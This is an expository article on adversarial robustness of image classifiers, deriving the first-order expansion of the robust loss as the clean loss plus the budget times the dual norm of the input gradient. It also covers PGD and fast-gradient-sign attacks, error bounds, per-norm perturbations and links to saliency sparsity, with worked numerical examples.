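# The first-order expansion of the robust loss into a dual-norm penalty on the input gradient

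## What is the robust loss, and why approximate it?

The robust loss of a classifier is the largest loss that an adversary can cause by changing an input within a fixed limit. It matters because image classifiers that do well on ordinary photographs can fail on altered copies that look identical to a person. Nobody has an efficient way to compute the robust loss exactly for neural networks in general, so researchers approximate it. When the limit is small, the simplest approximation is a first-order expansion, which equals the ordinary loss plus the limit times a norm of the loss's gradient with respect to the input.

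### A classifier and its two gradients

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, x, with one number for each colour value of each pixel, and returns a probability for each possible label. Most current classifiers are neural networks. Their basic unit, the neuron, computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function (Petersen and Zech, *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, 2025). A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights and constants of all the neurons are the network's parameters, θ.

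A loss function turns the network's output into a single number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, y. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. L(x) is the loss on the image x, omitting the label and the parameters from the notation. It is called the clean loss when x is an unaltered image.

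Training lowers the loss by changing θ, stepping down the gradient with respect to the parameters. This gradient measures how the loss responds to each weight while the image stays fixed. The input gradient, g, instead holds the parameters fixed and measures how the loss responds to each number in the image. An attacker steps up this gradient, changing the image to raise the loss.

The two gradients can have very different numbers of entries. An image from CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so g has 3,072 entries. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 316 million parameters on such images for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Computing either gradient still takes a forward pass, which runs the image through the network, and a backward pass, which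 works back through the layers to obtain derivatives. According to *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019), the two gradients take a similar amount of computation.

### Adversarial examples and budgets

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines an adversarial example as an input x + δ that the classifier gets wrong, where the perturbation δ is no larger than a budget ε in a stated norm. The definition assumes that the perturbation does not change the true label. Without this assumption, replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog could count as a successful attack.

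A very small perturbation budget is enough to destroy the accuracy of a normally trained network. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports a network that correctly labels 84.19% of test images on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Its accuracy fell to 0.00% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, when each colour value could change by at most 1/255.

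That fraction comes from how computers store images. Each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so 1/255 is one step of brightness in one colour. Limiting every value separately is only one way to bound a perturbation. The table compares three norms on a CIFAR-10 image. The L2 and L∞ budgets are standard, and the L1 budget of 1 is just an illustration.

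| Norm | How it measures δ | Budget | Largest change if only one value moves | Change per value if all 3,072 move equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 1 | 255 steps | 0.08 steps |
| L2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.5 | 127.5 steps | 2.3 steps |
| L∞ | Largest absolute change | 8/255 | 8 steps | 8 steps |

An L1 budget therefore suits an attacker who wants to change a few values a lot. Under L∞, changing one value doesn't reduce how much the others can change, so the attacker can move all of them to the limit at once. On ImageNet the standard L∞ budget is 4/255. At the usual resolution of 224 × 224 pixels, an image has 150,528 color values, and each can move by up to four intensity levels. Each change is inconspicuous, but their combined L2 length can reach about 6.1.

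Budgets in different norms are hard to compare for the same reason. A perturbation that uses the full 8/255 on every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the standard L2 budget of 0.5. Consistent with this, Bunzel (2026) finds in *VanillaBench* that 20 published models built for the L2 budget classify 76.4% of attacked images correctly on average, compared with 53.4% for 98 models built for the L∞ budget. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but Bunzel also treats the L2 budget as the weaker threat.

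A norm also only approximates whether two images look the same to a person. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had altered within the 8/255 budget to fool their best network. From this small study, they estimate that the original label no longer fit roughly 10% of the images. A person would therefore also make some of the errors that researchers count against a network at this budget.

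### The robust loss and the min-max problem

With a norm and a budget fixed, the robust loss at x is

max over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ).

The robust loss is never smaller than the clean loss, because δ = 0 is always an allowed perturbation, and it never decreases as the budget grows. If the robust cross-entropy is below ln 2, about 0.69, the network gives the correct label a probability above one half at every allowed perturbation, so no attack within the budget can change its answer.

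This makes the robust loss a natural thing to train on. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the problem in the form that most later work uses. For n training images it reads

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(xᵢ + δᵢ).

The inner maximisation is an attack that finds the perturbation of each image that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice, adversarial training uses an attack to solve the inner problem approximately before each update of θ.

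The outer problem is also difficult because the maximum can have kinks where the worst perturbation switches from one to another. By Danskin's theorem, a classical result, if a single perturbation attains the maximum, one can differentiate the maximum by holding that perturbation fixed and differentiating the loss there. Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, consider the assumption of a single maximizer too strong for most real situations and complain that machine learning researchers largely ignore the problem. Mądry and colleagues did acknowledge that their networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. They computed gradients this way anyway, and the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

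### Why the inner maximum is hard

As a function of δ, the loss L of a neural network has many local maxima, and finding one doesn't tell an attacker whether a higher one exists elsewhere in the budget. If L were concave in δ, any local maximum would also be the global one, so an attacker could reliably find it by gradient ascent.

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) proves that, for ReLU networks, it is NP-hard to find the worst perturbation within a box, which is the region an L∞ budget allows. An efficient method that worked for every ReLU network would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method.

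*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows why the exact maximum is hard to compute by encoding 3-SAT in a ReLU network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of m clauses, each joining three conditions with "or". Each logical variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and each clause becomes four ReLU neurons in a single hidden layer. Rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so the maximum always occurs at some true-or-false assignment. The maximum is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied. All the clauses can be satisfied exactly when u is zero, so computing the maximum solves the 3-SAT problem.

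The problem can remain hard even when the network's weights are not finely tuned. Soltanalian proves, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that adding a little random noise to the weights does not make the problem easy in general. Approximation can also be hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of about ln n of the smallest L1 perturbation that fools a network with n neurons.

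These are all worst-case theorems, and Soltanalian states that they do not show typical trained networks to be hard. Experiments by Mądry and colleagues suggest that such networks are not. They attacked individual images from CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST, using 100,000 random starting points for each image. The attacks ended at many different peaks of the loss, far apart but very similar in height. The experiments cannot rule out an isolated higher peak, but they suggest that an attacker using gradients will rarely do much better by trying again.

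### Projected gradient descent and its cost

The attack in those experiments was projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name comes from descending on the negative of the loss, which is the same as climbing the loss.) For an L∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Pick a random δ with every entry between −ε and ε.
2. Run a forward and a backward pass at x + δ to get the input gradient there.
3. Move every entry of δ by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
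4. Cut any entry that has left the range from −ε to ε back to the nearest end of it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until K steps are complete.

Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of 2/255 inside a budget of 8/255, and on MNIST with forty steps of 0.01 inside a budget of 0.3.

PGD gives only a lower bound on the robust loss, however many steps it takes, because it finds one allowed perturbation and a worse one may exist. For the same reason, robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget, can overstate a model's robustness, and a stronger attack can only lower it. One ImageNet model in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) has a robust accuracy of 48.4% against PGD with 100 steps and 42.4% against AutoAttack, at the same budget of 4/255. AutoAttack can also give too high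 a figure. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 model that scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, until a more tailored attack reduced its score to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of a model from Bartoldson and colleagues.

Step 2 makes PGD slow. Each of the K steps needs a forward and a backward pass, and updating the parameters needs one more of each, so Shafahi and colleagues and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) estimate that adversarial training takes about K + 1 times as much computation as normal training. Bartoldson and colleagues use a finer count, in which a backward pass that computes only the input gradient takes about as much computation as a forward pass, or half as much as a full backward pass. Their own recipe, which uses ten PGD steps and a loss that compares clean and attacked images, takes the equivalent of about 27 forward passes per update, nine times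 the 3 needed for normal training.

Measured training times roughly match the simple count. Shafahi and colleagues report that training on CIFAR-10 took 780 minutes normally and 5,418 minutes with seven-step PGD, a factor of 6.9 compared with a predicted 8. With three steps, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured a factor of 3.9, compared with a predicted 4. Such multipliers are most burdensome for the largest runs. The best model of Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic images, each only 32 pixels wide, and took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

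Search can be made much faster without a formula, so training time alone doesn't justify using one. Shafahi and colleagues compute the weight and input gradients in the same backward pass and train on each batch several times in a row, so the perturbation builds up over the repeats. With eight repeats, training took 785 minutes and the network reached 46.8% robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 45.8% for the network that took 5,418 minutes to train. But a formula also shows which property of the network makes the robust loss large and how that property depends on the adversary's norm, whereas a search returns only a perturbation and a loss value.

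### The first-order formula

The first-order formula avoids the search by treating the loss as linear over the whole budget, with its slope given by the input gradient at the clean image. The robust loss is then approximately the clean loss plus the budget times the dual norm of the input gradient. The dual norm is the largest increase in this linear loss per unit of perturbation, where the perturbation is measured in the adversary's norm.

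Evaluating the formula takes one forward and one backward pass at the clean image. Training on it takes more computation, because computing the update requires differentiating an expression that already contains a gradient. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five passes per batch for a penalty of this kind, compared with two for normal training and eight for adversarial training with three PGD steps.

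## How does the worst-case loss become the clean loss plus a gradient penalty?

Once the loss is treated as linear, the adversary simply moves in the steepest direction as far as the budget allows. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015) derives the resulting penalty for a family of norms. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a shorter proof of only a few lines.

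### The derivation

If L is differentiable at x, the loss at a perturbed input is

L(x + δ) = L(x) + g·δ + r(δ).

Here g·δ multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the perturbation and adds up the products, and r(δ) is the error of the linear approximation. If we drop r(δ), the adversary maximises L(x) + g·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The clean loss L(x) doesn't depend on δ, so the adversary only needs to maximise g·δ.

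Now write δ = εu. Scaling a vector by ε scales its norm by ε, so the condition ‖δ‖ ≤ ε becomes ‖u‖ ≤ 1, and the budget comes out as a factor:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of g·δ = ε × (max over ‖u‖ ≤ 1 of g·u).

The maximum on the right no longer involves ε. It depends only on the gradient and on the adversary's norm, and it is exactly the definition of the dual norm:

‖g‖_* = max over ‖u‖ ≤ 1 of g·u.

Putting this back gives the first-order formula:

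robust loss ≈ L(x) + ε‖g‖_*.

The dual norm depends on the norm that bounds the perturbation. For g = (4, 1) and an L∞ budget, each entry of u can be anything from −1 to 1, so 4u₁ + u₂ is largest at u = (1, 1) and the dual norm is 5. This is the L1 norm of g, the sum of its absolute entries. Under an L2 budget, the maximizing u points along g, and the dual norm is the ordinary length of g, √17, or about 4.12.

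The dual norm satisfies the definition of a norm. Doubling g doubles every product g·u, so it doubles the maximum. The maximum for a sum of two gradients is at most the sum of their separate maxima, because the same u must be used for both gradients in the sum. The maximum is zero only if g is zero, because a step along any nonzero g gives a positive product.

The definition also implies that g·δ ≤ ‖g‖_*‖δ‖ for every δ, as the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) points out. For the Lp norms this is Hölder's inequality, and Zhao derives the formula directly from it.

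Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, start from the absolute change in the loss and reach the same penalty, because δ and −δ have the same norm and the linear part can therefore fall by as much as it can rise. They also stress that the dual norm appears only because the adversary fits the perturbation to the gradient. Random noise that is equally likely to be δ or −δ leaves a linear loss unchanged on average.

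### Why the error shrinks faster than the budget

Pang and colleagues write their result with an equals sign, which is correct only for the linearised loss. For the real loss, the remainder r(δ) could in principle make the result inaccurate. Even if r(δ) becomes small along each fixed direction as the budget shrinks, it might still be large in some direction at every budget, and an adversary would look for that direction.

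Because the loss is differentiable, for any tolerance η > 0 there is a radius within which the remainder satisfies |r(δ)| ≤ η‖δ‖ in every direction. If the budget ε is below that radius, then |r(δ)| ≤ ηε for every allowed perturbation.

The robust loss then has little room to move:

- No allowed perturbation can raise the loss above L(x) + ε‖g‖_* + ηε.
- If u attains the maximum in the dual norm, the perturbation εu raises the loss to at least L(x) + ε‖g‖_* − ηε.

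So the formula is off by at most ηε. Since this works for any η, the error divided by the budget goes to zero as the budget does. Mathematicians write such an error as o(ε). Another way to put the same result is

(robust loss − clean loss) / ε → ‖g‖_* as ε → 0.

If you plot the robust loss against the budget ε, the slope at ε = 0 is exactly ‖g‖_*. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues caution that higher-order terms may still dominate at a finite budget. Experiments are needed to determine how much these terms matter in a trained network.

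### A bound on the error

An error that is o(ε) could still be large at the budget someone actually cares about. Getting a number requires a limit on how quickly the gradient changes. Suppose that the loss is differentiable throughout the budget and that, for every allowed δ,

‖∇L(x + δ) − g‖_* ≤ β‖δ‖.

Here ∇L(x + δ) is the input gradient at the perturbed point. The gradient is Lipschitz with constant β, meaning that its change, measured in the dual norm, is at most β times the size of the perturbation, measured in the adversary's norm.

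Walk in a straight line from x to x + δ and add up the slope along the way. The part that the linear approximation misses is

r(δ) = ∫₀¹ (∇L(x + tδ) − g)·δ dt.

At a fraction t of the way along the path, the gradient has changed by at most βt‖δ‖, so the integrand is at most βt‖δ‖². Integrating over t from 0 to 1 gives |r(δ)| ≤ β‖δ‖²/2, which is at most βε²/2 when ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. By the same two-sided argument as before, the formula is within βε²/2 of the robust loss.

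*Acceleration Methods* (2021), a monograph on optimisation, proves the upper half of this bound for any norm, without assuming convexity. The lower half follows by applying the upper half to −L. If the loss is convex in the input, r(δ) is never negative, so the formula never exceeds the robust loss.

*Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017) assumes less smoothness. It allows the gradient to change by at most h‖δ‖^κ, for some constant h and some κ between 0 and 1, and the error is then at most hε^(1+κ). With κ = 1 and h = β, this bound is twice as large as βε²/2, because it uses the largest change in the gradient for the whole path from the clean input to the perturbed one instead of averaging the change along the path.

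The bound also helps define a "small" budget. The penalty ε‖g‖_* and the error bound βε²/2 are equal when ε = 2‖g‖_*/β. Well below that budget, the formula's error must be small compared with the penalty, but near it the bound guarantees very little. The guarantee therefore extends to larger budgets when the loss is steeper or less sharply curved.

### A worked example

Take L(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₁x₂ at the point (1, 2). The clean loss is 1 + 2 = 3. The partial derivatives are 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁, so the gradient is (4, 1), and its dual norm under an L∞ budget is 5. With a budget of 0.1, the formula gives 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.5.

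This function is simple enough to find the exact answer too. Moving by (a, b) gives

L(1 + a, 2 + b) = 3 + 4a + b + a² + ab.

For budgets up to 1, the loss never decreases as a or b increases, so the worst perturbation sets both to their maximum. At a = b = 0.1, the loss is 3 + 0.5 + 0.02 = 3.52.

We find β by bounding the change in the gradient. A move of (a, b) changes the gradient by (2a + b, a). If |a| and |b| are both at most t, the absolute values of the entries of this change add up to at most 3t + t = 4t, so β = 4.

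| L∞ budget | Formula | Exact robust loss | Error | Bound βε²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 3.52 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 3.05 | 3.0502 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

Cutting the perturbation budget tenfold cuts the approximation error a hundredfold. The penalty falls only tenfold, so the error also shrinks tenfold relative to the penalty.

At this starting point, the error equals the bound because the steepest direction, (1, 1), happens to be the most curved as well. At (1, −4), the gradient is (−2, 1), and the worst perturbation at a budget of 0.1 is (−0.1, 0.1). The terms a² and ab cancel, so the function rises by exactly the 0.3 that the formula gives, although the bound allows an error of up to 0.02.

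The constant β also depends on the norm. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) notes that a function whose gradient is Lipschitz under one norm also has a Lipschitz gradient under every other norm, but that the smallest valid constant varies. For this function, the constant is 4 under L∞ and about 2.41 under L2.

### When the conditions fail

The derivation assumes that the loss is differentiable at x, that the budget is small enough for the loss's curvature to have little effect, and that the input can move in any direction. Each assumption can fail for image classifiers.

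A ReLU network has kinks where neurons switch on or off. The gradient may not exist at a kink and can jump across it, and where it jumps, no finite β works for a budget that extends past the kink. For example, the one-variable loss max(0, x) is differentiable at x = −0.05 with a gradient of zero, and the formula is exact there for every budget up to 0.05. At a budget of 0.1, the formula still predicts a worst-case loss of zero, but the adversary can reach x = 0.05, where the loss is 0.05. The o(ε) result still holds at x = −0.05, but it does not determine how small the budget must be for the formula to be accurate.

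A zero gradient causes trouble even without kinks, because the formula then predicts no increase and anything the adversary gains comes from higher-order terms. In the two-variable example, the gradient is zero at (0, 0), but an L∞ budget of 0.1 still raises the loss from 0 to 0.02. Lyu and colleagues give the next term of the expansion for L2 budgets as ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. When g = 0, the adversary has only H to choose a direction from.

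The input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is often small. Pang and colleagues show that it is a sum of the gradients of score differences between labels, weighted by the probabilities the network assigns to the wrong labels. If the network assigns the correct label a probability of 0.9999, the weights sum to 0.0001. The penalty can then be tiny even if a perturbation within the budget would change the network's answer.

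The third condition fails because colour values have to stay between 0 and 1. If a pixel is already at 1 and the loss rises with its brightness, the adversary can't increase the loss by brightening it. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem in their theorem by assuming that inputs can take any real value.

Suppose that x₂ cannot exceed 2 in the worked example. The adversary can then gain only by raising x₁, and the exact robust losses at budgets of 0.1 and 0.01 are 3.41 and 3.0401. The formula still gives 3.5 and 3.05, so its error falls from 0.09 to 0.0099, only about ninefold. Shrinking the budget won't fix this, because the slope is wrong. Maximising g·u over only those directions that keep the input in range lowers the slope from 5 to 4. The formula then gives 3.4 and 3.04, and the error again falls a hundredfold.

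### From one image to a dataset

In the min-max problem each training image has its own perturbation, so the formula applies to each image separately and the averaging comes afterwards:

average robust loss ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ L(xᵢ) + ε × (1/n) Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖_*.

The penalty is the average of the gradient norms, not the norm of the average gradient. Suppose two images have the gradients (4, 1) and (−4, −1). Under an L∞ budget of ε, each gradient has a dual norm of 5, so the average penalty is 5ε. The average gradient is (0, 0), so a penalty on its norm would be zero even though the loss on each image can rise by 5ε to first order. *UniGame* (2025), which applies the formula to perturbations of a multimodal model's internal representation, also takes the norm before averaging.

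The norm of the average gradient applies to a different problem, in which the adversary must add the same perturbation to every image. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (2023) presents an attack of this kind, building on a method that averages the gradients over a batch of images and then steps along the signs of the average. Having to share one perturbation cannot help the adversary, which is consistent with the norm of an average never being larger than the average of the norms.

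Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, let the adversary perturb some images more than others, as long as a chosen average of the perturbation sizes stays within ε. If the limit is on the root mean square of the sizes, the penalty becomes ε times the root mean square of the dual norms. If the limit applies to each image separately, as is usual, their theorem gives ε times the plain average of the dual norms. *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (2026) extends expansions of this type to higher powers of ε.

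If two images have gradients with dual norms of 1 and 7, then to first order the usual adversary raises their average loss by 4ε, while the adversary with the shared budget raises it by 5ε by perturbing the first image by 0.2ε and the second by 1.4ε.

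## Why does an L-infinity budget give an L1 penalty?

An L∞ budget limits each coordinate separately, so the adversary moves every coordinate by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Coordinate i adds ε|gᵢ| to the linearised loss, so the total increase is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient g. An L2 or L1 budget limits the coordinates jointly, so the perturbation and the penalty are different.

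### Hölder's inequality for an L∞ budget

For any perturbation δ,

g·δ = Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ ≤ Σᵢ |gᵢ||δᵢ| ≤ ‖δ‖_∞ Σᵢ |gᵢ| = ‖g‖₁‖δ‖_∞.

The first step holds because a number is never larger than its absolute value, and the second because ‖δ‖_∞ is the largest |δᵢ|. The result is Hölder's inequality for the L1 and L∞ norms. If ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε, the perturbation can raise the linearised loss by at most ε‖g‖₁.

The adversary can reach this limit. The first step is an equality when no product gᵢδᵢ is negative, and the second when |δᵢ| = ‖δ‖_∞ wherever gᵢ is not zero. Both hold for

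δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ),

where the sign is 1, −1 or 0. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this perturbation into an attack, the fast gradient sign method. A coordinate with a tiny gradient moves just as far as one with a huge gradient. Where the gradient is exactly zero, the coordinate can take any allowed value without affecting the linearised loss.

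### L2, L1 and the norms in between

Under an L2 budget, the worst perturbation δ points along the gradient g. If both vectors are scaled to length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2g·δ/(‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂). This can't be negative, so g·δ ≤ ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality only when the two vectors have the same direction. The worst perturbation is therefore δ = εg/‖g‖₂, and it raises the linearised loss by ε‖g‖₂. The adversary spreads the perturbation across coordinates rather than putting it all into the steepest one because L2 adds up squares, so the first small change to any coordinate uses very little of the budget.

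An L1 budget charges the same price for a unit of change in every coordinate, so the adversary buys only where the return is highest. The proof is the L∞ proof with g and δ swapped:

g·δ ≤ Σᵢ |gᵢ||δᵢ| ≤ ‖g‖_∞‖δ‖₁.

Equality requires every changed coordinate to have the largest |gᵢ| and to move in the direction of its gradient's sign. If several coordinates tie for the largest |gᵢ|, the perturbation can be split among them in any proportion.

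The same approach covers every Lp budget with p between 1 and infinity. Define q by 1/p + 1/q = 1 and scale the vectors so that ‖δ‖_p = 1 and ‖g‖_q = 1. Young's inequality states that ab ≤ aᵖ/p + b^q/q for non-negative a and b, with equality exactly when aᵖ = b^q. Applying it to each coordinate and adding up gives

Σᵢ |gᵢ||δᵢ| ≤ 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Undoing the scaling gives the general form of Hölder's inequality, g·δ ≤ ‖g‖_q‖δ‖_p. For the scaled vectors, equality needs |δᵢ|ᵖ = |gᵢ|^q, which is the same as |δᵢ| = |gᵢ|^(q−1) because q/p = q − 1. With matching signs and the budget restored, the worst perturbation is

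δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ)(|gᵢ|/‖g‖_q)^(q−1).

Lyu and colleagues derive the same expression with a Lagrange multiplier and write the exponent as 1/(p − 1), which is the same number.

The exponent controls how strongly the perturbation is concentrated on steep coordinates. As p goes to infinity, the exponent goes to 0 and every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves equally far. At p = 2 the exponent is 1, so each coordinate's change is proportional to its gradient entry. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and the perturbation concentrates on the steepest coordinate, or splits evenly among those tied for steepest.

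The table works this out for g = (0.5, −2, 0, 1) and ε = 0.1.

| Budget | Exponent q − 1 | Worst perturbation | Dual norm of g | Rise in the linearised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0 | (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.1) | L1: 3.5 | 0.35 |
| L4 | 1/3 | (0.056, −0.090, 0, 0.071) | L4/3: 2.78 | 0.278 |
| L2 | 1 | (0.022, −0.087, 0, 0.044) | L2: 2.29 | 0.229 |
| L1 | No finite value | (0, −0.1, 0, 0) | L∞: 2 | 0.2 |

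Using the wrong perturbation for a budget raises the loss by less than the budget allows. If you shrink the L∞ perturbation until its L2 length is 0.1, it raises the loss by 0.202, while the best L2 perturbation of that length raises it by 0.229.

The L1 formula that Lyu and colleagues print mistakenly omits the absolute value and the sign. In the example, an adversary following it would choose the fourth entry, the largest positive one, and raise the loss by only 0.1.

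### Why random noise does so much less

Suppose we add 0.1 or −0.1 to each coordinate at random instead of attacking. In the example, the linearised loss then rises or falls by 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 or 0.05, and all eight outcomes are equally likely. The average change is zero, as it is for any noise with mean zero.

A single random draw still changes the loss, but usually much less than the attack does. With independent random signs, the change in the linearised loss has a standard deviation of ε‖g‖₂, compared with a worst case of ε‖g‖₁. If all d gradient entries have the same magnitude, the worst case is √d standard deviations above the mean, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 entries.

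The noise affects the average loss only through the loss's curvature. To second order, this effect is ½ε² times the trace of H, the sum of the second derivatives along each coordinate. It therefore shrinks with the square of the budget ε, while the adversary's gain shrinks in proportion to ε. Lyu and colleagues recall an older result that training with Gaussian noise amounts to penalising this trace.

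Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether random noise could replace adversarial examples in training. They used MNIST and maxout networks, whose neurons output the largest of several weighted sums. A normally trained network misclassified 89.4% of images under the sign attack with ε = 0.25. Training with random ±ε noise in every pixel gave an error rate of 86.2%, and noise drawn uniformly from −ε to ε gave 90.4%. Training on the sign attack reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

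### Comparing budgets across norms

With the same ε, every perturbation that fits the L1 budget also fits the L2 budget, and every perturbation that fits the L2 budget also fits the L∞ budget. The L∞ adversary can therefore always raise the loss at least as much as the other two, whatever the gradient, so the rises in the table are not evidence that it is more dangerous than an L1 adversary.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues propose rescaling the budgets by the input dimension:

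ε_p = ε_∞ d^(1/p).

The budget ε_p = ε_∞·d^(1/p) is the Lp norm of a perturbation that changes all d coordinates by ε_∞. If the gradient entries all have magnitude a, then ‖g‖_q = a·d^(1/q), and the first-order rise in the loss, ε_p‖g‖_q, is ε_∞·d·a for every p.

Real gradients have entries of different sizes, so the rescaling favours adversaries that can concentrate on the largest entries. In the four-coordinate example, ε_∞ = 0.1 corresponds to ε₂ = 0.2 and ε₁ = 0.4. The rises become 0.35 for L∞, 0.458 for L2 and 0.8 for L1. This reverses the order in the table, as it must, because the L∞ budget now fits inside the L2 budget, which fits inside the L1 budget.

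Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also defend the rule with a signal-to-noise argument. They want the worst perturbation to have the same L2 length, relative to the image, under each norm. This works for L2 and L∞, where the length is ε_∞√d if no gradient entry is zero. It fails for L1, because an adversary who puts the whole budget on one coordinate produces a perturbation of length ε_∞d. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L∞ budget of 8/255 would correspond to an L1 budget of about 96. That would let an attacker move at least 96 colour values across their whole range, which seems easy to see.

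Experiments support the rule for L2 and L∞. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained small image networks on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on either the L1 or the L2 norm of the input gradient. After rescaling, the two penalties gave almost the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability to small attacks. The average L1 and L2 norms of the gradients were also almost exactly proportional across the trained networks, with the same slope for every training method. They note that one would expect this if the gradient entries behaved like uncorrelated random numbers with mean zero and equal variance.

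The choice of which norm to penalise matters because the ratio between the two norms depends on the shape of the gradient, and training a network hard enough against one of them might change that shape.

### What an L1 penalty rewards

The input gradients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½) both have an L2 norm of 1, so an L2 adversary gains equally from either. Their L1 norms are 1 and 2, so an L∞ adversary gains twice as much from the second. A network that has to resist L∞ attacks therefore does better with its gradient concentrated in a few coordinates. The L∞ norms of the two gradients are 1 and ½, so resisting L1 attacks should favour a gradient spread over many coordinates.

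The L1 norm also falls as much when a small entry shrinks as when a large entry shrinks by the same amount. In g = (0.5, −2, 0, 1), changing the first entry from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the L1 norm by 0.1, as does changing the second from −2 to −1.9. The first change reduces the L2 norm by only 0.02. In a linear classifier, the gradient entries are multiples of the weights, so penalizing the L1 norm drives weights to zero, as in Lasso regression.

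Lyu and colleagues disliked the L1 penalty because it treats the coordinate axes as special directions, which they thought might hurt performance. They preferred the L2 penalty, which depends only on the gradient's length. But a penalty that favors gradients concentrated in a few coordinates could be useful to someone who wants to know which pixels a network relies on.

For this purpose, researchers often look at a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the network's output. In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020) found that L∞ adversarial training makes such explanations sparser. They tested convolutional networks on images of digits and clothing, using two attribution methods, which assign each input a share of the output. In these networks, an L1 penalty on the weights produced much less sparse explanations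 than adversarial training did at comparable accuracy, though in logistic regression it did almost as well. Sparse weights therefore don't seem to explain the effect in deep networks, so the input gradient is a plausible cause.

### The total-variation objective

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, give a theoretical explanation for two-layer ReLU networks. They consider two classes, with labels 0 and 1, and a network with a single output f(x) that should be high for label 1. For each training image, let Vᵢ be the furthest that the adversary can push the output towards the wrong label:

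- If yᵢ = 0, then Vᵢ = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of f(xᵢ + δ) − f(xᵢ).
- If yᵢ = 1, then Vᵢ = f(xᵢ) − min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of f(xᵢ + δ).

The team studies networks that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + (1/n) Σᵢ Vᵢ + λR(θ).

ℓ is the loss as a function of the output and the label. R(θ) is weight decay, half the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets its strength. The average of Vᵢ/ε is a nonlocal total variation. Total variation measures how much a function changes over its domain, and this version is nonlocal because it depends on f throughout the budget around xᵢ, not only on the slope at xᵢ. For a small budget and a smooth f, the first-order derivation for L also applies to f, so Vᵢ ≈ ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖_*.

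### When it coincides with adversarial training

Lunk and colleagues state in one passage that this objective, without the weight decay, is the same as adversarial training for the L1 loss |f(x) − y|. In another, they make the claim only for the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. Both statements rest on a result that Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021) prove in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, and the statements are consistent under its conditions.

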